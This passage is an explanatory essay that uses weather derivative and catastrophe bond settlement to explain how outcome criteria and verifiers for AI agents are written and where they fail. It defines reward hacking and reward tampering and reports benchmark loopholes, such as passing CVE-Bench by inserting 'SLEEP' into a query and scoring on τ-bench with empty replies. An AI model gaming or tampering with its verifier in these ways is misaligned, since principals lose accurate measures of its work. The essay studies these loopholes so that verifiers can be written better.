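# Writing verifiable outcome criteria for AI agents: lessons from weather derivative settlement

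## How weather derivatives pay out and how AI agents are graded

A weather derivative is a financial contract whose payment depends on a measured weather quantity, such as the temperature at an airport or the rainfall over a month. Businesses whose income depends on the weather use these contracts to offset losses from bad seasons. Because the measurement determines the payment, the parties have to agree beforehand whose measurement to use, what happens when a reading is missing or wrong, and who decides disputes.

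An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task for a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Like a weather contract, an agent's task contains an outcome criterion, which is the written rule that turns a measured result into success, failure or a score.

### An index in place of a loss

Ordinary insurance pays for a loss once the policyholder has proved it. A weather derivative pays according to an index, a number calculated from weather measurements using a formula in the contract. Researchers on a University of Sheffield project point out that the buyer's actual loss does not affect the payment, and Munich Re, a large seller of these contracts, does not ask its clients to prove a loss.

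*How Weather Derivatives Hedge Against Nature's Unpredictability* (Boyce, 2025) contrasts weather contracts, which often settle within 72 hours of the end of the risk period, with the lengthy insurance claims process. Boyce is a weather broker with an interest in the comparison, but weather contracts can settle quickly because nobody has to inspect a field or audit a company's accounts. Neither side of a contract ordinarily controls the temperature, whereas an insurance policyholder has some control over the size of a loss and a good deal over how to describe it. A hedge fund with no loss to prove can also trade a weather index, which gives businesses more counterparties.

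Those businesses include energy suppliers, farmers, wind farms and organisers of outdoor events. Each has to work out how closely the index tracks its own financial results. CME Group's *Hedging Weather Risk*, a lesson for new traders, describes an electricity company in Houston that expects $52 million of revenue in May. The company fears a cool month, in which customers would run their air conditioning less. It follows cooling degree days (CDD), which measure how far each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F, and estimates that a 1% fall in the month's CDD would reduce its revenue by 0.65%. With futures trading at 400 points and each point worth $20, it sells 4,225 contracts ($52 million × 0.65, divided by $8,000). May turns out cool and the index ends at 372. The company gains 28 points on every contract, or about $2.37 million, which equals the revenue shortfall its estimate predicts.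 Because the payout depends only on the index, the company would have received the same sum if its sales had held up or had fallen further for some other reason.

### One payout, step by step

Winter contracts on American cities mostly use heating degree days (HDD), a rough measure of how much heating a day calls for. Under the exchange's rules, CME Group's *CME Degree Days Index Futures*, the figure for one day is:

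HDD = the greater of 0 and 65°F − (day's high + day's low) ÷ 2

The index is the sum of these daily figures over a calendar month.

A day with a high of 41°F and a low of 28°F has an average of 34.5°F and adds 30.5 HDD. The average is the midpoint of the high and low, so a day that spent twenty hours near 28°F and briefly reached 41°F counts the same as one that warmed and cooled evenly between them. A day that averages 70°F adds zero rather than subtracting five, so warm days never reduce the total already accumulated that month.

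In the rules' example, the Chicago index for December 1998 is 940.5, or a little over 30 a day, so the 41°F day was typical for that month. Suppose a trader had bought one future at 900. Nothing is delivered under this kind of future. The buyer gains for each point the final index is above the purchase price and loses for each point it is below. Here the buyer gains 40.5 points, or $810 at CME's current $20 a point, and whoever sold at 900 loses $810.

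Settlement means fixing the final value of the index and making the payment based on it. Most of the $810 would have changed hands before then, because the exchange's clearing house credits one side and debits the other every day as the market price changes. At settlement, the measured index replaces the last market price, and the clearing house transfers the remaining difference.

### Exchange futures, private contracts and event contracts

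CME Group, the Chicago exchange operator, lists degree-day futures for 13 American cities and ties each city to one automated weather station. Every trader in a contract gets the same terms. Trading volumes are modest and uneven. Boyce gives a monthly average of about 11,500 temperature contracts in 2021 and 2022, 42,052 in 2023 and 20,660 in 2024. Exchanges are now extending the format to wind. CME Group (2026) announced wind power futures and options in August. In November, *ICE to launch European wind futures in weather derivatives expansion* (Willard, 2026) reported that Intercontinental Exchange, a rival operator, was launching 15 European contracts.

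Most weather trades are still negotiated privately, according to Boyce, and the two parties can pick their own station, period and amount per degree. They usually start from standard forms. *Documenting Weather Derivatives Transactions*, an article by lawyers in GlobalCapital, says that the energy trader Enron published the first of these in 1999 and that the Weather Risk Management Association, a trade body, then expanded them. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which maintains the standard paperwork for derivatives generally, now has its own. ISDA's *Confirmation of an OTC Weather Index Swap Transaction* covers heating, cooling and "critical precipitation" days, supplements the master agreement that governs all dealings between the two parties, and offers a choice of 28 meteorological offices.

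Private contracts can pay much more per degree than exchange futures. An old example in GlobalCapital's *AND NOW THE WEATHER* is an option that pays $5,000 for every CDD above 1,000. It would pay $200,000 if the summer ended at 1,040 CDDs and nothing if it ended at 990. The parties usually agree to cap the total payout.

An event contract is simpler. It is based on a yes/no question and, in the usual form described in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. The exchanges Kalshi and ForecastEx and the cryptocurrency-based platform Polymarket offer such contracts on daily high temperatures. On Kalshi, the contracts for each city and day cover a series of temperature ranges. In an example from Crosier (2026), *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature*,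 they run from "81°F or lower" through two-degree bands up to "90°F or higher". Together, the prices amount to a probability distribution for the next day's high.

Businesses can also hedge with these contracts. Brown (2025), in *Daily High Temperature Markets at ForecastEx*, imagines an electricity retailer with fixed-price customers that buys "yes" on 100°F at $0.40. If the day reaches 100°F, each contract returns $1.00, and the $0.60 gain helps cover the retailer's higher wholesale costs. One more degree on one day adds at most $20 to the value of a CME future, whatever the temperature, whereas this contract pays nothing at 99°F and the full $1.00 at 100°F.

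Kalshi's trading in weather and climate event contracts had risen 500% in a year and was on track for $1.1 billion annualised, according to the company's own figures in Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026). Kalshi has since begun letting users request contracts on areas as small as a square kilometre, according to CDC Gaming's *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades* (2026).

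### Who measures, who computes and who pays

Four bodies are involved in settling a weather contract on CME. The National Weather Service, a government agency, records the temperatures. Speedwell Settlement Services, an independent private firm, is the settlement agent, which means it checks the raw measurements, issues the final data and reports the index. The exchange writes the rules and adopts Speedwell's figure on the second business day after the month ends. Its clearing house then collects from the losing side and pays the winning side.

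The exchange can replace the settlement agent without changing much else in the contract. In a rule filing, *CME Degree Days Index Futures* (2021), CME Group replaced MDA Information Systems with Speedwell, starting with the October 2021 contracts. Both firms disclaimed any warranty for the data used to determine the payments.

No exchange calculates the payment on a private contract, so the parties name a calculation agent to do it. The calculation agent need not be neutral. In a Wells Fargo template, which covers a commodity swap rather than a weather swap, the bank is the calculation agent unless the master agreement names someone else.

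The division of labour varies among event contracts. According to Kalshi's *Weather Markets*, Kalshi settles daily temperature contracts on the National Weather Service's climate report and hourly ones on readings from The Weather Company, a commercial forecaster. The Weather Company screens readings against nearby stations and weather models, which is close to a settlement agent's work. Under the terms of its New York contract, *NHIGH*, Kalshi may also open a review of the outcome before it pays. Polymarket leaves the decision to its users. Anyone may post a bond and propose an outcome, others may challenge it, and holders of a digital token vote if the challenges persist.

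### How an agent is graded

AI agents are first graded during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make behaviour with a high reward more likely. The reward can come from a formula, such as the score in a game, or from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. For tasks with a checkable result, developers increasingly take the reward from a program that compares the answer to a maths problem with a key, runs tests on code, or confirms each step of a formal proof. The test, program, model or person that decides whether an agent succeeded is called the verifier.

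One common way to train a model on a verifier's verdicts is to compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries a programming task eight times, and the verifier gives 1 to the two attempts that pass the tests and 0 to the other six. These rewards are the algorithm's only information about the quality of the code. The average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt is 0.75 above average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below. The algorithm makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences (some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards). If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

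Developers use the same sort of check to measure a finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a verifier attached. In each task, SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark for software repair, gives the agent a real bug report from an open-source Python project. When the agent stops, a script applies its changes and runs two groups of tests. The first group, which failed until the project's own developers fixed the bug, checks that the agent repaired the fault. The second group, which passed both before and after the developers' fix, checks that the agent broke nothing else. The agent must pass both groups to complete the task, and its score is the share of tasks it completes.

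In paid work, payment or the next step of the work depends on the verdict. A software team may accept an agent's code once the automated tests pass and a colleague approves it. A firm that sells customer-service agents may charge for each resolved conversation, so its contract has to define "resolved". The contract might count a conversation as resolved if the customer does not ask for a human within a day. Such definitions tend to be looser than a benchmark's, and the verifier is often a busy person or another language model.

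A verifier gives a false positive when it grades a failure as a success, and a false negative when it grades a success as a failure.

### The two chains

A weather payment and an agent's grade pass through the same four links.

| Link | Weather future | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | The air at one airport over a month | The files, database or text that the agent leaves behind |
| Measurement | Recorded highs and lows, after the settlement agent's checks | Test results, a match with an answer key, or a judge's reading |
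| Index or score | Total HDD, for example 940.5 | Pass or fail, or a number such as 1 or 0 |
| Payment or training update | $20 a point, through the clearing house | A change in the model's parameters; in paid work, a fee or acceptance |

The table omits the purpose of the arrangement, such as protecting a utility's revenue or meeting a principal's actual need. Whoever writes the criterion picks some state of the world to stand for that purpose, and this choice is the earliest source of failure. In weather markets, the risk that the index doesn't match the loss it stands for is called basis risk. Similarly, an agent's code can pass every test and still be useless to the person who wanted it. Reward hacking is the usual term for an agent scoring well in a way the principal did not intend.

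At the measurement link, an instrument can be faulty, stop reporting or give a different reading from another instrument. Interactive Brokers describes a day on which three public reports for the same station implied highs of 88, 87 and 86°F, because each sampled or averaged the readings differently. Similarly, a software test that depends on a busy server may pass at noon and fail at one o'clock with the code unchanged. People can also interfere with the measurement deliberately, as in the suspected tampering at a weather station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport in 2026. AI agents can do something similar through reward tampering, the form of reward hacking in which the agent alters the measurement, the record or the scoring rule.

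Errors at the index or score link misapply the rule without changing the measurement. Traders quoted in Autodidacts' *All Polymarket temperature markets have disappeared* complained in May 2026 that a Miami contract on 86–87°F had resolved as "no" although the source showed 87°F. Their posts are weak evidence that this happened, but they illustrate this type of error well. A grading script that expects "0.5" and rejects "1/2" makes the same kind of error, producing a false negative.

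Even a correct score can have the wrong consequence. A losing trader may be unable to pay, a risk that clearing houses exist to absorb. In AI training, the code that applies the reward may be faulty. In 2019, OpenAI researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The raters kept giving offensive text low ratings, so the model learned to write more of it.

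## Naming the measurement that decides the outcome

A contract can base payment on a measured result only if someone outside the contract can check that result. Economists call a fact observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if a third party such as a court can also confirm it. Many facts that matter in business are observable but not verifiable, and a criterion that depends on one is hard to enforce even when both sides privately agree about what happened.

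### Observable and verifiable facts

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) models two firms that trade with each other. Each manager can see how much effort the other puts into the relationship but could not prove it to a court. Their contract therefore cannot reward effort and can only allocate ownership of the firms' assets. Whoever owns an asset decides on every use of it that the contract left open.

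Sometimes the parties to a contract do not know beforehand which fact to write down, even though a court could measure it. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many possible impurities and nobody can list them all at the start. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. A request to an AI agent to "clean up the code" has the same defect, because the user will recognise a bad result on sight but has not given an outsider anything to check.

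Tirole (1999) points out in *Incomplete Contracts* that enforcement also requires a court to understand the terms. One of Tirole's examples of a vague mandate is the US State Department's duty of "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States". Tirole also cites a 1988 paper by Oliver Hart and John Moore, which assumes that a court cannot find out who was at fault when a trade falls through. An unfinished agent task can raise the same difficulty. If a flight booking fails, the record may show only that no booking exists, not whether the agent gave up or the airline's server refused the request.

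Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole designed a scheme that would avoid this problem, which Hart explains using the same mine. The mine declares its cost of production, say $50 a tonne. The power plant, which knows the true cost, may challenge this by naming a lower figure, say $40. The mine then pays a large fine to a third party and decides whether to supply coal at $45, the midpoint. If its true cost is $40, it gains by supplying, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If its true cost is $50, it refuses, and the plant pays a fine for the false challenge. These penalties give the mine a reason to declare its true cost at the start, so no court has to measure it. Hart knows of no real contract that uses the scheme, and suspects that people are not rational enough to rely on it.

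A utility and its trading partner may both know that a mild January hurt the utility's sales, but a weather contract bases payment on a related fact that someone already measures and publishes. This lets an outsider look up the number and work out who owes what, but it also creates basis risk, the chance that the payment won't match the utility's actual loss.

### The regulator's four tests

Cash-settled contracts end in a payment rather than a delivery of goods. For these contracts, the *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges, requires the exchange to show that the published series used to calculate the payment is reliable, acceptable, publicly available and timely.

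The CFTC's *Core Principles and Other Requirements for Designated Contract Markets* (2012) explains these words in more detail. A reliable series accurately reflects what it represents, and its calculation limits the effect of unrepresentative data. An acceptable series is one that the businesses using the contract will trust, and an exchange can document that trust by interviewing people in the trade. The public should be able to see the figures, and the publisher should release them in time to calculate the payment when the contract expires.

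The CFTC wrote these tests with prices in mind, but it refers exchanges to the same standard for contracts that do not depend on a price, including weather contracts. For these contracts, it also tells exchanges to consider where the data come from, how the publisher computes the value, and whether anyone could obtain it before the official release.

The tests can conflict with the purpose of a hedge. An orchard owner's thermometer may give accurate, prompt readings that are a better guide to frost damage than those from an airport thirty miles away. But other traders cannot look them up and have little reason to accept readings from someone with money at stake. The airport station passes more of the tests, even though its readings track the loss less closely.

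Choosing a trustworthy publisher still leaves a choice among its numbers. The National Weather Service puts out several figures from the same thermometer.

### One station, one day, three highs

*Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values* (Brown, 2026) uses invented readings from one airport station to explain the conflicting highs of 88, 87 and 86°F mentioned earlier. The thermometer takes a reading every ten seconds, to a tenth of a degree Fahrenheit. The station averages each minute's readings if at least four arrived, and then averages over five minutes. By convention, a ten-second puff of hot air does not count as the day's high.

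The Weather Service's Daily Climatological Report gives the highest of these five-minute averages, rounded to a whole degree. In the example this is 87°F.

Airports also issue METARs, routine weather reports for aviation, usually once an hour at about 52 minutes past. Each METAR uses one of the same five-minute averages. On Brown's imaginary day, the temperature stays at 87°F for about half an hour between two METARs, so the highest hourly value is 86°F. Because hourly sampling can miss the peak, the highest hourly value can be lower than the highest five-minute average but never higher.

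The third source is the Weather Service's time-series viewer, which most traders watch during the day. It shows readings every five minutes, but the station's software first converts each whole Fahrenheit value to a whole Celsius value, and the Weather Service converts it back:

87°F → 30.6°C → 31°C → 87.8°F → 88°F

A true 88°F also becomes 31°C and comes back as 88°F, so a trader who sees 88°F on the screen cannot tell whether the true temperature was 87 or 88°F. This happens because nine consecutive Fahrenheit values have to fit into five Celsius ones. Only one value in every nine has a Celsius value to itself, as 77, 86 and 95°F do. Between 86 and 95°F, the viewer can never display 87, 89, 92 or 94°F. It shows the first two a degree too high and the last two a degree too low.

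The thermometer worked properly, and each report followed its own procedure. Yet a contract that pays if "the high temperature" is above 86°F would pay under the climatological report and the viewer but not under the hourly reports. A contract on a high above 87°F would pay only under the viewer. Until the parties name the report, the high temperature has no single value, so the contract's outcome is undetermined.

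Markets differ in which measurement they use. According to Brown, ForecastEx and other exchanges use both the climatological report and the hourly METARs to settle contracts. One reader who had lost money on a contract that used the website Weather Underground suggested a more accurate wording for the question: "what will the daily high be reported as by weather underground". Another reader wrote that the website ignores coded remarks in METARs that give six-hour and daily maximums, and that it misses the high about half the time, but gave no data for that rate. If the remarks include a maximum that the hourly values miss, "the METAR high" is ambiguous too.

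### How Kalshi and CME write the clause

Kalshi's New York contract specifies the maximum temperature for the date in the Weather Service's Daily Climate Report for Central Park. Kalshi also tells traders where to find this value. They open "Observed Weather" on the local forecast office's page, select Central Park, and find the row "Maximum" and the column "Observed Value" under "Temperature" and "Yesterday". This detail helps because climate reports also print the normal and record values for the date. Kalshi adds that these directions are only a convenience and may change, so the binding text is the definition of the underlying temperature.

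The terms are equally specific about the threshold. "Greater than 56 degrees" excludes 56, "less than" also excludes the number given, and "between" includes both ends. A trader who reads "greater than 56" as "56 or more" loses the whole dollar on a day that reaches exactly 56°F. Ties are ordinary because the report uses whole degrees.

The threshold clause depends on the rounding in the report. The series described earlier runs from "81°F or lower" through two-degree bands to "90°F or higher". When the report gives whole degrees, exactly one contract pays each day. If Kalshi switched to a source that reported tenths, a high of 83.4°F would fall between the 82–83 and 84–85 bands, and no contract in the series would pay.

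Kalshi's contract expires on the first morning after the data come out or a week after the date, whichever is sooner. Kalshi ignores revisions made after it expires.

CME Group identifies each weather station by its airport and WBAN number, a five-digit code for American stations. Its New York station is La Guardia Airport, WBAN 14732, whereas Kalshi uses Central Park, so two contracts on "New York" can settle on different temperatures for the same day.

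The hours of the day also need defining. For contracts up to September 2021, CME took the high and low "between midnight and 11:59 p.m." From October 2021 it specified 0000 to 2359 LST, or local standard time, which ignores daylight saving. In summer, that day runs from 1:00 a.m. to 12:59 a.m. the next day in clock time.

Suppose 1 June has a high of 84°F and a low of 66°F, and a cold front brings the temperature down to 60°F at 12:30 a.m. daylight saving time on 2 June. In standard time, that reading occurs at 11:30 p.m. on 1 June, so it becomes the low for 1 June. The day's average falls from 75 to 72°F and its cooling degree days from 10 to 7, a difference of $60 on each future. If 2 June gets colder still, its cooling degree days are the same under both time standards, so the difference remains in the monthly total.

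CME's rulebook defines even "daily average temperature" in two ways. For American cities, it is the midpoint of the day's high and low, while for Tokyo it is the average of 24 hourly readings, from 0100 that day to 0000 the next. The Tokyo method would give a noticeably lower average for the day in the earlier example, which warmed up only briefly.

CME's definition of the American average contains no rounding step, so an average of 34.5°F stays as it is, which is how the Chicago index could end at 940.5. If the settlement agent rounded each day's average up to a whole degree first, a 34.5°F day would add 30 HDD instead of 30.5. In a cold month, the high and low add up to an odd number on about half the days, so rounding would lower the index by roughly 7.75 points over 31 days, or $155 per future.

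A rule that calls for rounding must say how to round exact halves, including those below zero. A January day in Minneapolis with a high of 6°F and a low of −11°F averages −2.5°F. Rounding halves upwards gives −2°F and 67 HDD, while rounding them away from zero gives −3°F and 68 HDD. Programmers can introduce the same discrepancy without noticing. Python's built-in round() function rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 34.5 becomes 34, while most spreadsheets give 35.

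Settlement firms put these choices in writing. Xweather, a data company that now includes the long-established weather index supplier Speedwell Climate, has a specification for its settlement data that covers station identification, observation methods, units, rounding and publication schedules.

### Nine items to fix

Between them, these clauses deal with nine items. Each has a counterpart in an agent's task.

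| Item | Weather contract | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Maximum temperature, or the midpoint of high and low | The final database, the agent's reply, or both |
| Place | Central Park, or La Guardia (WBAN 14732) | The machine, folder or account that the verifier inspects |
| Time window | 0000 to 2359 local standard time | The actions that count and the moment of inspection |
| Unit | Degrees Fahrenheit | Seconds or milliseconds, dollars or cents |
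| Rounding | Whole degrees, or halves kept | Decimal places, tolerance and treatment of halves |
| Publisher | National Weather Service, with or without a settlement agent | The program, model or person that gives the verdict |
| Version | The daily climate report, or the hourly METARs | A fixed release of the tests, software and web pages |
| Comparison | Strictly greater than 56 | Exact match, partial match or a minimum score |
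| Deadline | Second business day after the month ends | The agent's time limit and the moment its grade becomes final |

Not every task needs nine separate clauses. A criterion that requires a particular file to exist, for example, needs no unit or rounding rule. But if a criterion omits an item that applies, whoever writes the verifier will decide it, perhaps by accepting a software default.

### The same omissions in agent benchmarks

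Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined how benchmark authors handle such choices. They compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from 17 benchmarks, earlier bug reports and their own experience. Leading AI companies use the benchmarks they collected, or the benchmarks had won awards at academic conferences. The checklist is organised around two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the verifier reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A third part of the checklist covers how developers report results and admit flaws.

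The team then applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the effect of the flaws it found. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting.

The best-known finding concerns τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles customer requests under an airline's or a shop's rules. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. For these tasks, the verifier checked that the database was unchanged at the end. An agent that returned empty responses also left the database unchanged, so it scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time.

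The database check worked as written, but the quantity it measured is the same whether the agent correctly refuses a request or does nothing. Requiring the agent's reply to tell the customer why the change is impossible would distinguish the two. Running an agent that does nothing through every task before release would have revealed the problem with little effort.

Zhu and colleagues found another poorly chosen quantity in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the intruder makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents from the delays. The verifier only checked the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by inserting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) draws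 a similar distinction between benchmarks that inspect the state an agent leaves behind and those that look at what its command returned. It gives the medical benchmark MedAgentBench as an example, where the verifier grades a change to a record from the agent's request and never reads the record afterwards.

The checklist study also describes flaws that correspond to the version and comparison items. OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, relied on live websites whose owners later changed layouts and addresses. These changes broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section and lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points. In some τ-bench tasks, the verifier only checked that the right text appeared somewhere in the reply, so an agent could pass by printing the entire database. Comparisons can also be too strict. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which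 unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%.

Time windows are harder to define when the environment changes during a task. If a meeting moves while an agent is arranging travel to it, a fair verifier must check whether the agent had a chance to see the change before it acted. *EnvOS* (2026) presents checks for such tasks. They cover when the change happened relative to what the agent had seen, and whether evidence of the change reached the agent.

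*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to search for flaws in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported that 25.7% of the tasks had a major issue, meaning one serious enough to make the task unsolvable. The rate was 14.1% for coding tasks, 20.6% for agent and tool-use tasks and 42.2% for safety tasks. Removing the faulty tasks changed the ranking of models and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, by 9.9%.

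A weather trader would recognize two of the study's examples. In one, the agent is told to "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a secondary key that isn't in the instructions. In the other, the test compares a program's output with a stored text that ends in a blank line break, and fails a correct program that omits the break. An exact threshold is little help if the question can reasonably be read in two ways. Even in mathematics, where the answer key is usually an exact number, 65% of the major issues were in the instructions.

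The AI auditor makes mistakes, so 25.7% is a rough estimate. Wang and colleagues compared its findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed independently. It found 14 in a fuller mode that also reads records of agents' attempts. On a biology benchmark, only half of its findings strictly matched faults on an expert list, and about 71% matched at least partially. Some of the rest may be real faults that the experts missed, and others are probably false alarms.

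Benchmark authors increasingly use a program to determine the verdict. ALE, a benchmark of long professional tasks, uses a language model as judge for under 7% of its workflows, according to *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). Some evidence supports this preference. *EnvOS* cites a 2026 study by Wei and colleagues in which fixed programs agreed with human adjudicators more often than a model judge did.

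The CFTC's public-availability test is harder to apply to AI agents. The checklist asks developers to publish their tasks and grading code but keep the answers away from the agent and out of training data. Weather traders can read yesterday's high without affecting tomorrow's, but an agent that has seen the answers can pass without the ability being tested. A workable compromise is to give the principal and an outside auditor the full criterion and the answers, and to give the agent everything except the answers.

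An auditor also needs a record detailed enough to check the verdict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. For each run, the auditors decided whether the agent had failed, the verifier had rejected a success, or the task was broken. They used a fourth category, insufficient evidence, for runs whose records did not contain enough information to decide.

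## When the measurement passes and the purpose fails

An outcome criterion can settle all nine items and still measure the wrong thing. A contract on La Guardia's temperature can pay exactly what the index requires but leave a gas supplier short of money if its customers live forty miles inland.

### The arithmetic of basis risk

*Basis Risk and Weather Hedging Effectiveness* (Woodard and Garcia, 2007) distinguishes three types of basis risk, which is the mismatch between a contract's index and the buyer's loss. Local basis risk exists even when the weather station is beside the field, because weather only partly determines the harvest. Geographic basis risk is the extra mismatch from using a distant station. Product basis risk is the difference in fit between two kinds of contract, such as temperature contracts and rainfall contracts.

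Measurement error is the difference between the reading and the true temperature at the station. A better instrument reduces it, but basis risk would remain even with a perfect one.

Suppose a company's loss varies from year to year with a standard deviation of σL, the index varies with a standard deviation of σI, and the correlation between them is r. The company buys h contracts, each paying $1 per point of the index. The variance of the loss it still bears is:

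σL² − 2hrσLσI + h²σI²

The variance is smallest when h = rσL/σI, where it equals (1 − r²)σL². At r = 0.8, the best hedge of this kind leaves 36% of the variance, or 60% of the standard deviation, so a company whose results typically vary by $10 million a year would still see them vary by $6 million.

| Correlation of index and loss | Variance left | Standard deviation left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
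| 0.8 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 31% |

The formula for h also means that a company should buy less cover when the index tracks its losses poorly. If it ignores r and buys enough to match the full variation in its losses (h = σL/σI), it is left with 2(1 − r) of the original variance. That is 40% at r = 0.8. When r is below 0.5, it is more than 100%, so the hedge adds risk.

Rohrer, of the Swiss firm Meteodat, writes that sellers often point to a high correlation between the weather station and the buyer's location. Rohrer argues that in most cases the distribution of the residuals, the differences the hedge leaves uncovered, matters more to the buyer. A correlation describes all years together, but a buyer cares most about the bad ones, and an index might follow nineteen ordinary winters closely and miss a disastrous twentieth.

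Woodard and Garcia counted only shortfalls in their study of Illinois corn from 1971 to 2005. They found that weather contracts based on distant cities could still be useful, and that distance did less harm when they hedged larger areas.

### Malawi's drought policy

In 2015, Malawi paid $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer affiliated with the African Union. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, explains that the insurer's model used satellite rainfall data to estimate whether the maize crop had enough water. The model converted any shortfall into a number of people affected, and then into the cost of helping them. The policy would pay if the model showed more than 1.39 million people affected and a cost above $58.58 million. The payment was a share of the excess, up to $30 million.

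A severe drought followed. In May 2016, an official assessment with UN participation found that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The insurer's model put the number affected at 20,594, so the policy paid nothing.

African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the satellite data agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges. The model had also worked as expected with its settings. But those settings were for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, and many farmers had switched to a 90-day variety. According to Reeves, local researchers estimated that the faster variety made up 60% of the maize planted. This variety suffered more because later rain could not make up for a dry spell at the wrong moment.

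Correcting the crop in the model raised its estimate to about 2 million. The insurer issued an amended policy and in November 2016 announced a payment of about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, although Malawi's plan had counted on a payout in May 2016 so that food distribution could start by August. The payment covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

ActionAid campaigns against this kind of insurance, and Reeves blames the model's whole design, including its failure to account for rising food prices or damage from the previous year's floods and drought. According to VOA, the insurer rejected the report's findings. Both sides agree about the maize, but it probably explains only part of the gap. The corrected figure was still less than a third of the official assessment, though the two counts are not strictly comparable.

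Reeves also reports that, in its interim explanation for the mistake, the insurer said its staff had concentrated on fitting the model to past droughts. Any estimate of r has this weakness because it comes from past years, and the relation between index and loss can change even while the instruments work perfectly.

An earlier Malawian scheme failed for a simpler reason. For four years the country held derivatives on a national average drought index. They never paid out, even during droughts, because rain in one region always kept the average from crossing the threshold.

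### Two hurricanes and one bond

A catastrophe bond is a loan whose investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The World Bank arranged a $150 million bond for Jamaica in 2024. Its terms divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for a storm's central pressure (stronger storms have lower pressure). Jamaica would receive at least 30% of the money if a hurricane's centre crossed a box with its pressure at or below that box's threshold, and more if the storm was stronger.

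Jamaica's IBRD catastrophe bond paid nothing when Hurricane Beryl passed about 45 miles south of Kingston in July 2024. On the morning of 3 July, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Beryl Intermediate Advisory Number 19A* (2024) gave a central pressure of 952 millibars, with the storm still 125 miles from the city. By the time it brushed the coast, the pressure had risen to 959. Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, an early analysis, showed the centre crossing two of the bond's boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. The nearest box it missed had a threshold of 960. Plenum, a fund that held the bond, counted six boxes but also found the pressure too high in all of them, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

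In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa struck the island directly, and the same bond paid in full. According to the World Bank (2025), the calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, used the storm's path and central pressure as reported by the National Hurricane Center. It confirmed the $150 million payout nine days after landfall.

Commentators disagree about whether Beryl was a case of basis risk. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid* treats it as one because the storm did serious damage but did not meet the trigger. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn't trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reports that the V20, a group of countries highly exposed to climate change, complained that the rigid conditions protected investors and left Jamaica vulnerable. In the same article, Michael Bennett of the World Bank defends the trigger: "The parameter isn't the fine print, it is the print."

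Meenan, in *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, accepts that Beryl was a near miss. The bond would have paid Jamaica at least $45 million if the storm had tracked 15 km further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. But the bond's designers expected it to pay about once in 42 years. Beryl was only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to GDP, so storms that bad had been arriving about once every five years. Meenan concedes that this comparison is rough and based on few data, but the difference is large.

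Whether the bond worked depends on why Jamaica bought it. Jamaica's Ministry of Finance (2024), in *Update on the Disaster Risk Financing Instruments*, described it as protection against a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall. By that standard, the bond worked both times. If its purpose was to pay whenever a hurricane did heavy damage, it failed in 2024. Nobody can judge whether a criterion fits its purpose unless that purpose is stated separately, and many agent tasks come with a test but no statement of purpose.

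### Rewarding the part that can be measured

The weather does not respond to a contract, but an agent's behaviour does respond to its reward. This can widen the gap between score and purpose even if the agent never deliberately exploits it. Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), give the standard argument, which concerns employees. It has four premises:

1. The principal wants several things from one job. A school wants its pupils to do well in tests and also to think for themselves.
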